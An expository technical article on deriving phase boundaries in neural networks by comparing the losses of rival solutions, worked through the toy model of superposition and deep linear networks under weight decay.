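# Deriving phase boundaries by comparing the loss and complexity of rival solutions

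## What it means to derive a phase boundary

A phase diagram maps conditions to states. In the diagram for water, the axes are temperature and pressure, and the regions are labelled ice, liquid and vapour. Researchers who study neural networks draw similar diagrams whose axes are training conditions, such as the number of examples or how often each input is zero. A network can often solve one task in several distinct ways, called candidate solutions, and each region of the diagram corresponds to one kind of solution. A phase boundary is the line where one solution replaces another.

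There are two ways to draw a phase boundary. One is to train networks at every point on a grid of conditions, look at what each one learned, and colour the cell to match. This gives a mapped diagram. The other is to write the combined loss and complexity of solutions A and B as functions of the conditions, then solve for the conditions at which the two totals are equal. This gives a derived diagram, which can look almost identical to a mapped one.

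In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed a measured map and a derived one side by side for a small network that must compress two inputs into a single number. For the measured map, they trained ten networks at each grid point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. For the derived map, they calculated the loss for three natural ways of setting the weights and coloured each point by the one with the lowest loss. Both maps show a sharp boundary.

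### Loss, weights and cost

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and its loss is a number that measures how badly it does its task with those weights. Training usually means gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of the loss and moves the weights a small step downhill.

The loss is like height in a landscape where every point is one setting of the weights. At a critical point, the ground is level in every direction. A critical point is a local minimum if no nearby point is lower, and a global minimum if no point anywhere is lower. It is a saddle if the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass. Gradient descent can stay near a saddle for a long time. Candidate solutions are usually critical points or connected families of them.

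The quantity being minimised can include more than error on the task. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so a solution that fits well with large weights can have a higher total than one that fits less well with small weights. A Bayesian calculation makes a similar trade-off. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any data arrive, and the data reweight the prior into the posterior. A solution gains posterior probability by fitting the data and by having many neighbours that fit about as well. Free energy combines these two contributions. Sometimes the two approaches are equivalent. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) used gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, and the distribution of weights it settles into is the posterior for a Gaussian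 prior.

Researchers tell candidate solutions apart without inspecting every weight by using an order parameter, a summary number that takes different values in different solutions. Rubin and colleagues use the overlap between a neuron's weights and the "teacher" weights that define the target. An overlap near zero means the neuron has learned nothing specific about the target.

### First-order and second-order transitions

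Suppose we want to minimize an objective that depends on a single condition, t. Solution A has value 1 for every t, and solution B has value 2t. B is lower when t < ½, and A is lower when t > ½. The minimum therefore rises along B's line until t = ½, then stays flat along A's. It is continuous at ½ because the two values are equal there, but its slope drops abruptly from 2 to 0, which makes the kink. The preferred weights jump at ½ because A and B are different places in the landscape. This is a first-order transition, for which *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) uses the physicists' name "level crossing".

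The second sketch uses a single objective, (t − 1)b² + b⁴, instead of rival curves. Here b is an order parameter. When t is above 1, both terms grow with |b|, so the minimum is at b = 0. When t falls below 1, b = 0 becomes a local maximum and two new minima move out from it, at b = ±√((1 − t)/2). Just below t = 1 these minima are still very close to zero, so the weights change gradually. The minimum value of the objective is 0 above t = 1 and −(1 − t)²/4 below it. Its slope in t is continuous and equals zero at the boundary, but its second derivative jumps from −½ below the boundary to 0 above it. This is a second-order transition, in which one solution grows continuously out of another.

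Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, turn the two sketches into a definition. They write L(a) for the lowest loss, penalty included, that any weights can reach when the condition has the value a. A transition has order n if the nth derivative of L(a) is the lowest one that is discontinuous. If a is the strength of a penalty, the slope of L(a) is the size of the best solution's penalty term before multiplying by a, so a kink in L(a) means that the complexity of the best solution changes abruptly.

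At a first-order transition, a derived line may differ from a mapped one because solution A can survive as a local minimum after B becomes the better solution. A network that starts near A can then stay there, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Such a solution is called metastable. Ziyin and Ueda prove that the lowest attainable loss of a finite-depth network cannot jump as the condition changes. They attribute the jumps that practitioners often see to training runs caught in local minima. Some derived diagrams show both metastable and equilibrium states. For example, *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) labels solutions that exist only as metastable states separately from the equilibrium ones.

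### Two uses of the phrase "phase change"

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes internally, tend to call any discontinuous change a "phase change". Elhage and colleagues explicitly use the term this way. Physicists usually reserve it for a discontinuity that arises as the system becomes infinitely large. The free energy of a finite system comes from adding up many smooth contributions, and for ordinary finite systems the result is also smooth, however steep, so true corners appear only in the limit. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) disputes that the limit is essential, arguing that large finite systems already represent phase transitions correctly, as "incipient singularities".

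For networks, the answer depends on whether the boundary comes from minimising a loss or from a posterior. Taking the smaller of two smooth functions can produce a corner without any limit, as it did with the lines 1 and 2t above. So a boundary that comes from minimising a loss can be perfectly sharp in a network with a handful of weights, and Ziyin and Ueda count it as an advantage of their theory that it applies at every model size. A posterior spreads probability over both solutions near the boundary, and with a finite number of examples the share of each changes steeply but smoothly.

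The vocabulary is even looser for diagrams that show how training unfolds rather than where it ends. According to *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026), there is no "established, canonical way" to define such a diagram when several settings of a model grow together, and the paper proposes its own definition.

### The toy model of superposition

Much of the work on derived boundaries uses one small network, the toy model that Elhage and colleagues built to study superposition. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a floppy ear in a picture of a dog. In the toy model, the features are the n entries of an input vector x. Each entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise is drawn uniformly between 0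 and 1.

The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is an m-by-n matrix of weights, b is a list of n adjustable offsets called biases, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and all inputs, where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

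Two numbers are enough to tell whether the network ignores a feature, gives it its own dimension, or stores it in superposition. The first is the length of the feature's column Wᵢ, which is near 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if it does not. The second is the sum of the squared projections of the other columns onto Wᵢ's direction, which measures how much the feature shares its direction with others.

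The ReLU makes superposition useful. With W = [1, −1], two features share one dimension. If only the first is active, with value 0.6, then h = 0.6, and the two outputs before the ReLU are 0.6 and −0.6. The ReLU sets the negative output to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If both features are active at 0.6, they cancel, leaving h = 0, and both are lost. This arrangement therefore gains from storing a second feature but loses when both are active, which happens less often in sparser data. Without the ReLU, the −0.6 would remain as an error, and Elhage and colleagues note that a linear network never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions.

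A slightly larger case has five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the data are dense, the trained network stores only the two most important features. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Later papers vary the setup. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, take the limit of extreme sparsity, in which no two features are active together. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, study a larger problem with 10,000 equally important features. They vary the number of dimensions m and find that narrow networks leave some features out entirely, even though all features are statistically alike, while wide networks store every feature.

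Guo and colleagues derive how that boundary scales by comparing the loss from leaving a feature out, which does not depend on m, with the loss from storing it, which comes from interference with the other stored features and shrinks as m grows. The two losses become comparable when m is of the order of k log(n/k), where k is the average number of active features, and the trained networks follow this scaling. Yet the transition is continuous, with the fraction of features stored rising smoothly to 1. Each stored feature interferes with the others, so the loss from storing a feature increases as the network fills up. Setting two losses equal can therefore locate a boundary without determining the order of the transition, which requires checking whether the weights jump.

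### What a map can get wrong, and what a derivation can

A mapped diagram records what training produced, even where training failed. Bal (2026) found an example when remapping the toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. One row of the grid had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have had its own dimension. But at sparsities of 0.95 and 0.99, about 8% and 82% of the features came out as superposed because the networks had not finished training. Very sparse features appear in few batches of data, and 1,500 steps were too few to learn them. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Bal caught the error because the right answer for that row was obvious in advance, which is not the case for most cells of a map.

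The colouring rule can also mislead. In another of Bal's cells, with 160 features in 20 dimensions, the usual measure of how much of a dimension each feature occupies fell below the cut-off for "not represented", even though the columns of W were longer than 1. The network was storing every feature, spread thinly over many overlapping directions.

Even a careful experimental map does not explain why its boundaries fall where they do. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained ten networks per cell of the map and kept the best. Ordinary networks showed sharp boundaries. In networks divided into several "experts", of which only one handles a given input, the boundaries mostly blurred, and between sparsities of roughly 0.48 and 0.7 some diagrams became a patchwork. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that rival ways of storing a feature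 have comparable loss there. This is a plausible guess that a derivation could check. Often no derivation exists yet. For example, *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) maps three phases of training by experiment and leaves the calculation of their boundaries to future work.

Derivations can also mislead, because they compare only the solutions someone thought to include. When Elhage and colleagues extended their analysis to three features in two dimensions, they compared four arrangements and left out a fifth, in which all three features share the space. If an omitted arrangement is optimal in some region, the derived diagram is wrong there, and the algebra will not reveal the error.

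### From candidates to a tested boundary

A full derivation goes through five steps.

1. Name the candidate solutions, whether from theory, from symmetry or from looking at trained networks.
2. Compute the cost of each as a function of the conditions. In the smallest models this gives an exact formula; larger ones need approximations or measured estimates.
3. Solve for the conditions at which two costs are equal, and check that no third candidate is cheaper at that point.
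4. Test the predicted boundary, either by sampling from the posterior or by running gradient descent. Chen and colleagues keep these apart. A Bayesian transition is a switch in which solution holds more posterior probability as the number of examples changes, a dynamical transition is a move from near one critical point to near another during a training run, and neither has to come with the other.
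5. Judge what the boundary explains.

The last and least mechanical step is to judge whether a derived boundary explains a mechanism or only describes where it appears. If the predicted boundary matches the observed one, the balance of loss and complexity might be the reason one solution gives way to the other. But the calculation compares two whole solutions, while gradient descent follows the local slope from wherever it starts. The formula might therefore summarize where the change occurs without giving the reason, which could lie, for instance, in the path that training takes.

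## Comparing the losses of rival solutions by hand

The smallest case in which features outnumber dimensions has two features and one dimension. W is then a pair of numbers, [w₁, w₂], and the loss of any pair is an average simple enough to calculate by hand. Elhage and colleagues compare three natural choices. W = [1, 0] stores the first feature and ignores the second, and W = [0, 1] does the reverse. The antipodal solution, W = [1, −1], stores both features in superposition, pointing in opposite directions.

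The first feature has importance 1, and the second, the "extra" feature, has importance I. Both have sparsity S, so each is active with probability p = 1 − S, called the density. We start by setting all the biases to zero.

### Three losses and two boundaries

With W = [1, 0], the hidden number is h = x₁. The first output is always right and the second is always zero, so the error is x₂. That feature is active with probability p, and x² averages 1/3 when x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the loss is Ip/3. Swapping the two features gives p/3 for W = [0, 1].

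The antipodal solution has h = x₁ − x₂ and makes no error unless both features are active. Suppose both are, and x₁ is the larger. The first output is x₁ − x₂, which falls short by x₂. The second output is zero, because the ReLU removes the negative number, and it also falls short by x₂. So each output misses by the smaller of the two values. The chance that two uniform numbers both exceed t is (1 − t)², which makes the average square of the smaller one

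∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

Both features are active with probability p², so the three losses are:

- W = [1, 0]: Ip/3
- W = [0, 1]: p/3
- W = [1, −1]: p²(1 + I)/6

Superposition compares better with ignoring a feature as the density p falls, because its loss scales with a higher power of p. Halving p halves the loss from ignoring a feature but cuts the loss of the antipodal solution to a quarter.

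When I is below 1, the cheaper feature to ignore is the extra one, so the antipodal solution's rival is [1, 0]. Setting Ip/3 equal to p²(1 + I)/6 gives the boundary

p = 2I/(1 + I).

When I is above 1, the rival is [0, 1] and the boundary is

p = 2/(1 + I).

The antipodal solution has the lower loss at densities below these values. As a check, when I = 1/2 the boundary is at p = 2/3, and the two losses are equal there. Ignoring the extra feature gives a loss of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the antipodal solution gives 4/9 × 3/2 × 1/6 = 1/9. The remaining candidate, [0, 1], has a higher loss of 2/9.

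On a logarithmic scale of importance, the boundary is a symmetrical hump. It peaks at p = 1 when the features are equally important and falls to p = 2/11, or about 0.18, at I = 0.1 and I = 10. The transition is first-order because the slope of the lowest loss with respect to p changes abruptly at the boundary. For I below 1, the slope drops from 2I/3 to I/3 as p rises past the boundary. Elhage and colleagues also use the kink where the loss functions cross to confirm that their theoretical transition is first-order.

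### The trained diagram

For the trained diagram, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the extra feature from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both features from 1 down to 0.01. The colour of each point shows how long the extra feature's column is and how much it overlaps with the other feature's column. Each point averages the nine networks they kept.

The trained and theoretical diagrams both contain the three expected regions, but the trained one is blurry near the point where the regions meet. Averaging alone could produce some blur, because if five of the nine networks end up antipodal and four ignore a feature, their average describes none of them. An exact calculation gave a different explanation and also revealed a solution missing from the list.

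### The solution that was not on the list

In a comment published alongside Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath derived the expected loss of the bias-free model for every W. His calculation treats the zeros in the data as spikes of probability and handles each ReLU by integrating only over the inputs that make its argument positive. The loss surface has a minimum near w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2 when sparsity is low and both features are important. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised such a solution could exist without correlated features.

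Both of its outputs equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each misses its target by half the difference between x₁ and x₂. Each feature has variance p/3 − p²/4, and for independent features the average of (x₁ − x₂)² is twice that variance. Weighting the two squared errors by 1 and I gives a total loss of p(4 − 3p)(1 + I)/24.

Now go back to the point that passed the check, with I = 1/2 and p = 2/3:

| Candidate | Loss without biases | Loss at I = 1/2, p = 2/3 |
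|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | Ip/3 | 1/9 |
| [0, 1] | p/3 | 2/9 |
| [1, −1] | p²(1 + I)/6 | 1/9 |
| [1/√2, 1/√2] | p(4 − 3p)(1 + I)/24 | 1/12 |

The same-sign solution beats both of the candidates that were supposed to be tied for best, so the point is not on a boundary of the bias-free model, even though the algebra was right. With the fourth candidate included, the same-sign solution beats the antipodal one at every density above 4/7, whatever the importance. This removes the top of the hump, and the old boundary remains only below that density, where I is below 0.4 or above 2.5.

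The same-sign solution does well because ignoring a feature adds a lot to the loss when there is no bias. The output for an ignored feature is always zero, although the feature's average is p/2. The same-sign solution instead outputs half the sum of the two features, which is a crude estimate of either one but is right on average.

### An exact landscape at equal importance

In a short conference talk, *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, Gerraty (2023) worked through the bias-free case with both importances equal to 1, giving the loss for every pair of weights and finding all the critical points. These are a local maximum at zero, the same-sign solution, the antipodal solution, and the mirror images of those two solutions with both signs flipped.

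Neither [1, 0] nor [0, 1] is among them. The loss has a nonzero slope at [1, 0]. Raising w₂ slightly above zero lowers the loss because the second output then becomes positive on average. So training without biases could not converge to two of the three natural candidates.

Gerraty also lets the length of the antipodal solution adapt. Its squared weights are

w₁² = w₂² = (3 + 5S)/(2(1 + 3S)),

which falls from 3/2 for fully dense data towards 1 as the data become very sparse. Longer columns help because, when both features are active, the outputs fall short. The price is that a feature active alone comes out too large. In sparse data features are mostly active alone, so there is little to gain from lengthening. The two losses are then:

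- same-sign: (1 − S)(1 + 3S)/12
- antipodal: (1 − S)²(7 + 25S)/(24(1 + 3S))

Both are zero at S = 1. Dividing out the common factor 1 − S and setting the rest equal leaves a quadratic, 43S² − 6S − 5 = 0, whose positive root is

S = (3 + 4√14)/43 ≈ 0.418.

If the antipodal columns have length 1 instead, the crossing is at S = 3/7, or about 0.429, so adapting the length moves the boundary by only about 0.01. Leaving out the same-sign solution causes a much larger error. With only the three original candidates, the antipodal solution has the lowest loss at every sparsity above zero when the features are equally important, so the derived diagram shows the wrong solution over the first two-fifths of the sparsity axis.

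The product w₁w₂ is an order parameter here. It jumps from 1/2 to about −1.13 at the crossing, so this transition is first-order too.

Gerraty shows that both solutions remain local minima at every sparsity below 1, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves upward in different directions. At the same-sign solution they are (1 − S)² and ⅔(7 − 3S)(1 − S). Both are positive, but the first is only 0.01 at 90% sparsity, so the loss is nearly flat in that direction. Either solution can therefore be metastable on the side of the crossing where the other has lower loss. McGrath adds that, near a transition, the global minimum can have a considerably smaller basin of attraction than its rivals, so that far fewer starting points lead to it.

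### What an output bias changes

The networks in the trained diagram did have biases, and this alters the comparison a good deal. A bias lets the network set an ignored feature to its average value, p/2, instead of zero. The remaining error is the feature's variance, so the cost of ignoring the extra feature drops from Ip/3 to

I(p/3 − p²/4).

At I = 1/2 and p = 2/3, it drops from 1/9 to 1/18. The notebook *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* shows the effect in a linear version of the model, trained with importances of 1 and 0.1. On dense data, the bias for the less important feature settled near 0.5, the average of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At 80% sparsity, the feature's average value was much closer to zero, and so was the bias.

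If the antipodal solution keeps its zero biases, the boundary for I below 1 becomes p = 4I/(2 + 5I). At I = 1/2, the boundary density falls from 2/3 to 4/9. At equal importance (I = 1) it is 4/7, so the regions for [1, 0] and [0, 1], which met only at a corner without biases, now share a border along I = 1 from a density of 4/7 up to 1.

This comparison is still uneven because only one candidate has its best bias. A small positive bias also helps the antipodal solution, whose outputs are too low when both features are active. With unit columns, equal importance and the best bias for each candidate, the crossing moves back up from a density of 0.57 to about 0.63. The antipodal solution's best bias at that point is roughly 0.15.

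The bias also removes the advantage of the same-sign solution. That solution's outputs are already right on average, so a constant offset cannot improve them. Its loss is (1 + I)/2 times the variance of a feature, while the loss from ignoring the extra feature is now I times that variance. Ignoring the extra feature therefore gives a lower loss for every I below 1 and the same loss at I = 1. When the features are equally important, a linear model with biases has the same loss for every direction of W, as long as the column pair has unit length. *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* reports results consistent with this. On dense data with equal importances, the learned direction changed from one training run to the next.

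So the missing solution is a serious omission from the bias-free diagram but a much smaller one for networks with biases. In the paper, Elhage and colleagues identify their theoretical candidates by W alone and leave the loss formulas to an accompanying notebook. Anyone rebuilding the diagram needs to establish whether the networks have biases before looking for missing solutions.

### Three features in two dimensions

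In their version with three features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues again varied the importance of one extra feature and trained networks for comparison. Without biases, and with columns of unit length, the losses of their four candidates follow from the ones above:

- ignore the extra feature: Ip/3
- ignore one of the other two: p/3
- put the extra feature in an antipodal pair with one of the others: p²(1 + I)/6
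- put the other two in an antipodal pair and give the extra feature its own dimension: p²/3

For I below 1, the boundary between ignoring the extra feature and pairing it is the same curve as before, p = 2I/(1 + I). For I above 1, the last candidate has the lowest loss at every density below 1, so there is a vertical border at I = 1. An extra feature that matters more than the others gets its own dimension however sparse the data are, because the other two features can share the remaining dimension. With only one dimension, the extra feature had to share whenever p fell below 2/(1 + I).

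The omitted fifth arrangement sets the three columns at 120 degrees to one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, analyzes this arrangement. If one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and the reconstruction is exact. If all three are active at the same strength, they cancel, and the hidden state is the same as for an empty input.

The omission doesn't matter for features that are uniform when active, at least without biases and with unit columns. When two features in the triangle are active, each output falls short by the smaller of its own value and half the other's. The average square of that shortfall is only 1/16, against 1/6 for an antipodal pair, but the triangle has three pairs that can interfere and the antipodal arrangement has one. At equal importance, the triangle's total loss is p²(3 + p)/8, which is always more than the antipodal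 arrangement's p²/3. Unequal importance does not make the triangle the better solution.

The answer reverses for features that are either 0 or 1. An antipodal pair then has a loss of 2p², since both outputs are off by 1 whenever both features are active. The triangle's loss is 3p²(1 + p)/2, which is lower whenever p is below 1/3. Leaving the triangle off the list of candidates therefore gives the wrong result for these features, although it did no harm for the previous kind of data.

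### A crossing measured from trained solutions

With more features, exact formulas soon become unwieldy, but we can still measure the losses and compare them. Elhage and colleagues did this for five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time. The solution is a regular pentagon. They then changed the density of one feature. The other four columns moved away from that feature's column when it was denser and towards it when it was sparser. Once the feature was sparse enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, with the sparse feature's column at zero.

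Gradient descent had more trouble with this problem than with even three hidden dimensions, so they fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. The failed fits were still useful because, plotted together, they show the loss of each geometry on both sides of the transition, including where that geometry is no longer the best. The two loss curves cross, which identifies the transition as first-order.

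Keeping the best run is better for finding a boundary than averaging nine runs, the method used for the two-feature diagram. The best run approximates the global minimum, whereas the average includes networks stuck in worse solutions. Neither method helps if no run finds the best solution.

### Errors the method invites

The most damaging error is an incomplete list of candidates. In small models, one can look for missing solutions by minimising the loss numerically over all the weights, at a few points of the diagram and from many starting positions. Another remedy is to choose a model simple enough to optimise without a list. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) does this with a network that uses squared activations to compute a weighted sum of squared features.

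They describe a solution by each feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it occupies. A feature has capacity 1 if it has its own dimension, 1/2 if it belongs to an antipodal pair, and 0 if the network ignores it. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. In their model the loss depends only on the capacities and the lengths of the columns, so finding the best solution means deciding how to divide the limited capacity among the features. At the optimum, a small increase in capacity lowers the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if the same increase would lower the loss by more than that amount at every capacity from 0 to 1, and none if it would always lower the loss by less.

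The boundaries then depend on the kurtosis k of the features, their average fourth power once they have been scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Sparser features have higher kurtosis. With N features in D dimensions, all of importance 1 except one of importance V, the odd one out is ignored when

V ≤ 2(N − 1)/((k − 3)D + 2(N − 1))

and gets its own dimension when

V ≥ (k − 1)(N − 1)/((k − 3)(D − 1) + 2(N − 1)).

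For six features in three dimensions, each uniform on a symmetric interval when active, k = 9/(5p), where p is the density. At a density of 0.1, the network ignores the odd feature if V is below about 0.18 and gives it a dimension of its own if V is above about 2.1. Between those values, the feature's capacity rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At a density of 0.6, k equals 3 and the range shrinks to the single point V = 1. In denser data, the feature never shares a dimension, and its capacity jumps from 0 to 1 at V = 1.

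This derivation cannot miss an arrangement, but it applies to a different model from Elhage and colleagues' reconstruction model. When Scherlis and colleagues trained both models, the reconstruction model had a large region where a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2, presumably because of antipodal pairs, and their own model did not. With six features in three dimensions, the reconstruction model also kept a feature in superposition even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. This did not happen with five dimensions, where there is only one more feature than there are dimensions, which agrees with the three-feature calculation above.

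A second error is to hold the candidates fixed when the real solutions move. This can shift a boundary slightly, as it did with the antipodal length, but it can also give the wrong order for a transition. If the losses of two fixed points in weight space cross with different slopes, the lower loss always has a kink there, so the method gives a first-order transition even where the true minimum moves gradually from one point to the other. McGrath found such a case in the bias-free model, where the minimum moves smoothly between two of the familiar kinds of solution as sparsity changes, and used it to explain the blurry patch in the trained diagram. The switch between the antipodal and same-sign solutions, however, appeared to be a real jump. The border between same-sign and [1, 0] is also an artefact of fixed candidates, because without biases the best non-negative weights turn gradually from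 the same-sign solution towards [1, 0] as the extra feature loses importance.

The remaining errors come from conventions, and they are easy to make because published formulas are not always consistent. Elhage and colleagues define the loss with the importance multiplying the squared error, but a later formula puts the importance inside the square, which in effect replaces I with I². At I = 1/2, this moves the boundary from a density of 2/3 to 0.4. They also write the bias with a plus sign in one place and a minus sign in another, so a "negative bias" can mean opposite things. Averaging over features instead of summing rescales every loss equally, so it doesn't move the boundaries.

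The distribution of the active values matters as much as any of these. For two equally important features that are 0 or 1, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares a loss of p for ignoring one feature with 2p² for the antipodal solution, so the losses cross at p = 1/2. The survey notes that predicting the ignored feature's average would do better than predicting zero, which reduces the loss from ignoring it to p(1 − p) and moves the crossing to 1/3. With uniform values and no biases, the same comparison put the crossing at 1. Elhage and colleagues call their choice of a uniform distribution arbitrary and mention an exponential one as equally natural. For exponential values, the three-candidate boundary becomes p = 4I/(1 + I) for I below 1. This exceeds 1 when I is above 1/3, so for importances between 1/3 and 3, the antipodal solution has a lower loss than ignoring a feature even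 when both features are always active.

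## Adding the cost of weights: weight decay, depth and dataset size

With weight decay, the boundary between two solutions depends on the strength of the penalty, γ. Let solution 1 have the lower error and solution 2 the smaller weights. If E is a solution's error and N the sum of its squared weights, its total cost is E + γN/2, and the two totals are equal when

γ = 2(E₂ − E₁)/(N₁ − N₂).

Solution 1 has the lower total loss below this strength, and solution 2 does above it. But E and N also depend on γ, because each solution's weights change as the penalty grows. A problem with a single target number is simple enough to show how much this matters.

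### One target and several factors

The network's output is a product of k adjustable numbers, and the output should equal a positive target s. This is a linear network with one neuron per layer and k − 1 hidden layers. Its cost is

½(a₁a₂⋯aₖ − s)² + (γ/2)(a₁² + a₂² + ⋯ + aₖ²).

Many sets of factors give the same product, and the penalty is smallest when the factors are equal in size. For a product of 6, the squares of 1 and 6 add up to 37, those of 2 and 3 add up to 13, and those of two factors of √6 add up to 12. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) uses this to rewrite a penalty on the factors as a penalty on their product p. The smallest possible sum of squares is 2|p| for two factors and k|p|^(2/k) for k factors, so we only have to minimise over p.

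With one factor, the minimum is at p = s/(1 + γ). The output shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero, so there is no phase boundary.

With two factors, the cost is ½(p − s)² + γp for p ≥ 0. When γ < s, the minimum is at p = s − γ and the lowest cost is γs − γ²/2. When γ ≥ s, the minimum is at p = 0 and the lowest cost is s²/2. The transition at γ = s is second-order because the first derivative of the lowest cost with respect to γ falls continuously to zero there, while the second derivative jumps from −1 to 0.

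With three factors, call the common size a, so that p = a³. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives either a = 0 or

γ = a(s − a³).

The zero solution costs s²/2. The non-zero solution costs the same when a³ = s/2, and putting that into the equation for γ gives the boundary

γ = (s/2)^(4/3),

which is about 0.397 for s = 1. There the best product jumps from s/2 to 0, so the transition is first-order.

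The difference comes from how the penalty grows near zero. Raising the product from 0 to a small p reduces the error by about sp. With two factors the penalty rises by γp, so zero is stable only if γ exceeds s. With three factors it rises by (3γ/2)p^(2/3), which is larger than sp when p is small enough. Zero is therefore a local minimum at every positive γ, and the non-zero solution cannot merge with it gradually.

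Holding the candidates fixed is misleading here too. Suppose s = 1 and the non-zero solution is fixed at the exact fit, p = 1. With three factors, it has E = 0 and N = 3, so equating the totals puts the boundary at γ = 1/3 instead of 0.397. With two factors, it has N = 2, and the same calculation gives a jump at γ = 1/2. The true two-factor solution changes continuously and reaches zero at γ = 1, so fixing the candidates gives the wrong location and order for the transition.

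### Metastability and hysteresis

In the three-factor problem, we can calculate the range of γ over which the non-zero solution is metastable. With s = 1, this solution exists as long as γ = a(1 − a³) has a root. The right-hand side peaks at a³ = 1/4, where it equals ¾ × (1/4)^(1/3), or about 0.472. The non-zero solution is therefore metastable for γ between the phase boundary at 0.397 and 0.472. At the boundary, both solutions have a regularized loss of 0.5, and any path between them must reach a loss of at least 0.534.

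If we raise γ slowly from zero and let gradient descent settle after each step, the product falls gradually from 1 to 1/4, then collapses to 0 when γ passes 0.472. If we then lower γ, the product stays at 0 all the way back, because zero is still a local minimum. The state at a given γ therefore depends on how γ got there, which physicists call hysteresis. Although the derived boundary at 0.397 is correct, gradient descent doesn't switch solutions there in either direction.

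When a network is trained from scratch at one value of γ, the solution it reaches depends on its starting point in a similar way. At γ = 0.1, the total loss, including the weight penalty, is about 0.145 for the non-zero solution and 0.5 for the zero solution. Gradient descent still takes the three factors to zero if they start out equal and smaller than about 0.1.

Ziyin and Ueda saw this dependence in a linear network with two hidden layers, which they trained from starting weights with a standard deviation of either 0.3 or 0.01. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, one of the two groups of runs got stuck in the solution with the higher sum of loss and penalty. Runs with larger starting weights tended to reach the non-zero solution, and those with smaller ones tended to reach zero. When they started networks at zero and added noise to gradient descent, the loss of the deeper networks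 rose slowly and then dropped steeply, as expected if the noise has to carry the weights over a barrier.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, measured the effect in non-linear networks that predicted one number from two correlated ones. They either raised the penalty in steps, starting each network from the weights of the previous one, or started every network from random weights. With two hidden layers, the randomly started networks collapsed at weaker penalties, and near the transition some collapsed while others still found the more accurate solution. Both results are consistent with two local minima. A stricter test would also lower the penalty again from above the transition, as in the sweep just described.

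### How depth sets the order of the transition

The scalar example extends to any number of factors. For k of at least 3, the product just before the jump is s(k − 2)/(k − 1), and the same algebra gives the boundary. For s = 1:

| Factors | Hidden layers | Boundary γ | Product just before it | Non-zero solution survives to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | – | every γ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
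| 3 | 2 | 0.397 | 1/2 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.272 | 2/3 | 0.385 |

As the network gets deeper, the boundary moves towards γ = 0 and the jump approaches the full size of the target.

Ziyin and Ueda prove that the same pattern holds for a much larger family of networks. These networks are linear and predict a single number under squared error. Their hidden layers all have the same width, which can be any size, and every layer has the same weight decay. Random noise multiplies the hidden neurons, as in dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training. The theorems are about the global minimum, which training may or may not reach.

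With no hidden layer, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty, the lowest cost is a smooth function of γ and there is no transition. With one hidden layer there is a second-order transition at

γ = ‖E[xy]‖,

the length of the average of input times label, which measures how strongly the two are linearly related. In the scalar example this is just s. The width of the hidden layer does not enter. With two or more hidden layers there is a first-order transition at some positive γ. In the limit of infinite depth the lowest cost itself jumps, at γ = 0, so any penalty at all makes the zero solution the best one.

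The proofs rest on *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022), which gives the form of every global minimum up to a single unknown number. That number is the size of the last layer's weights, and it is the order parameter. For two or more hidden layers, its equation has no general closed solution, and Ziyin and Ueda give no formula for the boundary, but they can still establish the order of the transition. If the penalty is strong enough, zero is the only solution. Ziyin and colleagues also show that the weights in any non-zero solution at a given γ must exceed a definite minimum size (γ/s in the scalar case with three factors), so the best weights have to jump between zero and a size above that minimum.

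Ziyin and colleagues also give conditions for a non-zero solution to exist. With one neuron per layer and no noise, their expression for two hidden layers reduces to ¾s(s/4)^(1/3), which gives the 0.472 in the scalar example. The metastable solution disappears at this weight decay, so using it as the phase boundary would place the boundary too high.

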